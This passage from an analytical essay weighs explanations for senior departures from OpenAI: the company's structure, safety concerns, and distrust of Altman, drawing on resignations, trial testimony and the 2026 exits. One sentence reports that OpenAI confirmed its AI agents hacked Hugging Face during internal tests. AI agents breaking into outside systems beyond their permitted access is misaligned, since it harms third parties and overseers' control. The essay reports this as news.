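This is a change from 2024, when Siegler thought a stake in OpenAI might make it awkward for Apple to work with Google. Both views may have been right when he held them, because the sums had since grown so much that fewer companies could be selective about their partners. This also made Altman's job easier, since he could now plausibly raise money from a competitor's main backer.

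Siegler also has conflicts of interest, and by then he was disclosing more of them. In his January 2026 post *The Incredible Valuation Heights of the OpenAI "Constellations"*, about the value of companies founded by former OpenAI staff, he noted that Google, which supplies GV's money, had invested in Anthropic and, he believed, in Safe Superintelligence.

### "True perpetual fundraising"

Two days after the Amazon report, Siegler learned that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $830 billion, though SoftBank had not finished paying for its part of the previous round. In the last *Signal* of 2025, he called this "true perpetual fundraising" and "clearly necessary". He joked that the odd figure had to beat the valuation of Musk's SpaceX, then $800 billion. Evans reported that the round closed in the spring, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's valuation had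 risen more than fivefold in about 18 months, which supports Siegler's high opinion of Altman as a fundraiser.

He also explained how an unprofitable company could afford data centres on this scale. Lenders would hesitate to lend to OpenAI directly, so its partners borrowed the money and built the centres for OpenAI to use. In November 2025 Siegler cited a *Financial Times* estimate that this debt had reached about $100 billion. That month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, mentioned a possible government "backstop", and she and Altman had to explain that they weren't asking for a bailout. Siegler concluded in *IPOpenAI* (2025) that they wanted the government to help guarantee the loans. He admired Altman's skill as a dealmaker but worried that the deals had tied OpenAI so closely to the largest technology companies that a setback could spread through the market.

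Some of Altman's deals were also good publicity. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI use its characters in Sora, a video generator, and minutes later news broke that Disney had ordered Google to stop infringing its copyrights. "I mean, wow, that's one way to change the conversation", Siegler wrote in *OpenAI Strikes Back*. The effect was brief, and by the end of March, Spyglass' *Inklings* (2026) listed newsletter items headed "RIP Sora" and "Fall of Sora".

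Siegler expected the fundraising to lead to an IPO, because OpenAI needed more capital than private investors could provide, and he called 2027 "a pretty decent bet". In May 2026, reports that OpenAI was preparing to file came out on the same day as SpaceX's public filing and strong financial figures from Anthropic. He doubted this was a coincidence and wrote in *The Great AI IPO Race* that it felt like "jockeying". OpenAI filed confidentially on 8 June. According to PitchBook (2026), advisers then reportedly told the company that it could list that year for less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to seek the full $1 trillion. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target, which made Siegler's date look more likely.

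## Other explanations and the later evidence

The two main alternatives to Siegler's structural explanation are that people left because OpenAI neglected safety and that they left because they did not trust Altman. Former employees have argued for both, some under oath, so these explanations rest on better testimony than Siegler had. Much of that testimony became public only in 2025 and 2026, after his 2024 posts.

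### Leike, Kokotajlo and the safety staff

Jan Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts on 17 May 2024, which the forum summary *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduced. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute (processing power) and that its work was getting harder. Someone on the team told TechCrunch that the company often turned down its requests for compute. These disagreements and shortages were the background to Leike's complaint about "shiny products".

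Leike was unusually direct about why he resigned, naming both the dispute and a resource his team was short of. He then joined Anthropic, which is also a business, so his case favours the safety explanation over Siegler's.

Three months later, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, for *Exodus at OpenAI*. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only about 16 remained. Goldman named ten who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was published.

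The figure is an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, who said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other teams and were doing similar work there. Goldman gives no departure rate for the rest of the company. Still, OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, and a group that shrinks by nearly half while the company grows probably has a problem specific to that group.

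Kokotajlo also gave up his equity when he left, according to the forum summary. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, barred them from criticising the company for life. The exit papers included a provision for cancelling equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. The company promised not to take equity from people who refused to sign. Until then, anyone leaving had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so the polite or missing explanations of early 2024 are weak evidence of what people thought.

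OpenAI replied to Kokotajlo in general terms. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee in May and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. None of this addressed Leike's complaint about compute. Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought worries about AGI were overblown. They may be right, but employees who believed in the danger could still have resigned over it.

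Rosie Campbell's account comes closer to Siegler's. Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving her team. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

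The change in the organisation and the neglect of safety may be connected in Campbell's case, since she resigned after OpenAI became more commercial and then closed a safety team. Siegler would stress the commercial shift, and Leike the closure of the team. The difference matters mainly for what should have happened next. Campbell might well have stayed at a commercial company that kept her team, but finishing the conversion to a normal business would not have addressed her reason for leaving.

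### Sworn testimony about Altman

The most detailed complaint about Altman's conduct came from Sutskever, whose resignation began the 2024 run of departures. Musk's lawyers questioned him in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records him confirming that he sent a 52-page memo to the three outside directors before the November 2023 ouster. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and he wanted the directors to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also wrote a second memo, criticising Brockman.

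OpenAI's lawyer then found the memo's weak point, its reliance on secondhand claims. Most of its screenshots, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her claims with the other people involved. Murati had passed on one allegation, about how Altman's previous job had ended, from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time of the memo. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But he also testified from firsthand knowledge that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

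In recorded trial testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had sometimes been deceptive with her. Her testimony supports Sutskever's memo less than it seems to, because she had supplied most of his material and so their accounts of many of the incidents are not independent.

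The former directors' complaints were broader. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Helen Toner described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. Toner added that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for the ouster, so the directors' view was not fully independent of his. But they had also dealt with Altman themselves and could judge how he treated the board.

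Altman rejected the accusation, telling the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he attributed the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. Sutskever partly agreed with that criticism; in his deposition, he had called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

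AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Jurors never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the court made no finding about Altman's honesty. It also did not decide what OpenAI had promised, which matters for Siegler's argument. Siegler had assumed that early staff joined because of strict public promises, whereas OpenAI maintained that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

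Most of this testimony is about why people wanted Altman gone in 2023 rather than why they left in 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had resigned, he said he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. He had reasons to be tactful, because he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees and he still owned a stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed the memo despite those interests. He had accused his chief executive of lying and had tried and failed to have him fired, and it would be surprising if that had nothing to do with his departure six months later.

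Distrust of Altman and worry about safety are also hard to separate, because Sutskever and Kokotajlo both treated Altman's trustworthiness as a safety question. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and in their ability to handle AGI responsibly.

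### Departures after the conversion

If OpenAI's structure was driving people out, departures should have slowed once the structure changed. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025 that the change was complete. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and, as OpenAI describes it, consider everyone with a stake in the outcome. All stockholders now share in any rise in the company's value, and the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, Fortune (2025) reported.

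The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held shares then valued at about $130 billion. It planned to spend $25 billion, starting with health and protecting society against the risks of AI. OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* listed a nonprofit veto over new model releases among the results. Siegler had wanted OpenAI to drop the nonprofit structure for good. He could fairly say that the company went only part of the way, although investors got the ordinary shares he had thought a normal company needed.

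Senior people kept leaving. These are the main exits reported between April and August 2026:

| Month (2026) | Person | Position | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | Left as OpenAI broke up the project |
| April | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora | Left weeks after OpenAI said it would end the video generator |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Technology chief for business applications | Left on the same day as Weil and Peebles |
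| June | Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales | Left for the second time |
| July | Fidji Simo | CEO of applications | Stepped down after medical leave, stayed as an adviser |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Left during a reorganisation |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams | Left |
| By August | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, former head of mission alignment | Left |
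| By August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Left after less than a year, without an announcement |
| August | Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | Left to "start something new" |
| August | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Left after less than a year |
| August | Data centre chief | Led data centre plans | Left after OpenAI split the job among three executives |

Siegler's explanation fits few of these people. Weil, Simo, Dresser and Bakalar joined in 2024 or later, when OpenAI was already selling products to millions of people. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, noted that almost all of a group of senior women who had arrived about two years earlier were gone.

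Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018, before it had a for-profit arm, but he helped turn it into a business and built its first finance, legal and sales teams. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, quoted him as believing in OpenAI "more than ever". Forlini also pointed to a recent buyout of employees' shares. Two former employees said many people had made around $10 million from it. Siegler had suggested in 2024 that staff who had sold shares could afford to stop working, and by 2026 staff could make much more from selling them.

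A source told Axios that the departures were a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". That could be true of Dresser, since OpenAI immediately named a replacement from the security company Wiz. It could also be true of the data centre chief, whose job OpenAI had already largely dismantled, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. OpenAI also had a motive to change its commercial leaders. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) described the company as preparing to go public while fighting the perception that it had fallen behind Anthropic.

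But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and a company about to sell shares would prefer its departures to look planned. Brockman was more diplomatic in public, praising Dresser's work and presenting the change as a shift in what the business needed. Poor performance doesn't explain why Simo stepped back. In a note to staff quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she said she had relapsed with a chronic illness after putting off medical tests and treatment to avoid missing a day of work.

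The safety explanation fits the 2026 list better. Heidecke, Agarwal, Achiam and Bakalar had all worked on safety, alignment or ethics, and news of their exits came within about two months. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, writes that Heidecke's job went to an executive in charge of both research and safety. People worried about safety might see that as a conflict of interest, though a single executive could also give safety staff more influence over research. A few weeks after Heidecke's exit, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during internal tests. Wired, as cited by Axios, described the company's alignment teams as in a messy reorganisation at the time.

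Anyone who had accepted Leike's account in 2024 would have expected more such departures, because ordinary shares do not get safety researchers more compute. But neither Forlini nor Axios quotes any of the four on why they left, and without a statement like Leike's, a dispute over safety is only one possibility. A manager can also lose a job in a reorganisation without any disagreement about principle.

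The exits of 2026 therefore count against Siegler's view as a general explanation of turnover at OpenAI, but they can't show that he was wrong about 2024. The people who cared most about the founding promises had probably left by then, and a later change in the company's shares could not bring them back. The exits don't help to choose between the other explanations either. Altman was in charge throughout, so anyone who blamed his conduct would also have expected people to keep leaving.

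### Founders who left other labs

In January 2026 Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the startup. A third co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta the previous October. Siegler subtitled his post on the news "AI startups are losing co-founders like they're OpenAI". The joke fits poorly with his earlier argument, since Thinking Machines had no nonprofit past.

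Thinking Machines had other troubles besides the dispute over Zoph's firing. In his update, Siegler relayed claims that the startup had no clear product or strategy and was struggling to raise money. Those are good reasons to leave a startup, and OpenAI had none of these problems in 2024, so the comparison doesn't prove that the departures from both companies had the same cause. Still, Hess (2026), in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, treated an OpenAI exit as part of an industry-wide difficulty in keeping people, even with very large pay packages.

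Anthropic was the exception Siegler had noticed. Seven former leaders of OpenAI had founded it, and it was a public benefit corporation that sold AI models and raised huge sums. Its founders stayed, but one company is too little evidence to show why. Siegler could argue that it was because Anthropic had never changed from one kind of organisation into another. Leike might say it was because the company took safety seriously, and a critic of Altman might say it was because the founders trusted their chief executive.

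Zoph, Luke Metz and Schoenholz had all worked at OpenAI before, and they returned while Altman was still running it. Whatever they thought of his conduct or the company's attention to safety did not keep them away. Zoph left again after five months. Siegler had expected him to report directly to Simo, who went on leave in April, but Forlini gives no reason for Zoph's second departure.

### Where the leavers went

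By April 2026, people leaving OpenAI had gone mainly to Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and startups, according to The Next Web. The moves to Meta are the easiest to interpret, because Meta is a large public company that was offering AI researchers extraordinary pay. Going there doesn't suggest nostalgia for a nonprofit or a special concern for safety. It fits competition for talent better than any explanation based on a grievance.

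People could leave OpenAI for Anthropic for several reasons. Leike's move matches what he had said publicly about safety. Schulman's is harder to explain. Siegler counted him among the founders who had watched their mission change, while Goldman listed him among the departing safety researchers, so they explained the same resignation differently. Schulman then left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines, which neither explanation gave reason to expect.

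Startups founded by former OpenAI executives are also hard to interpret, because a founder can have both a grievance and an idea. Siegler thought Safe Superintelligence looked like a return to the original OpenAI, but Sutskever said in his deposition that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research".

Where executives went after leaving OpenAI is more useful for ruling out a motive than for finding one, and people who left together did not necessarily share a motive. Sutskever and Leike led the same team and announced their resignations on the same day, but Leike blamed the company's priorities and went to a competitor, while Sutskever spoke of a new idea and started his own lab.
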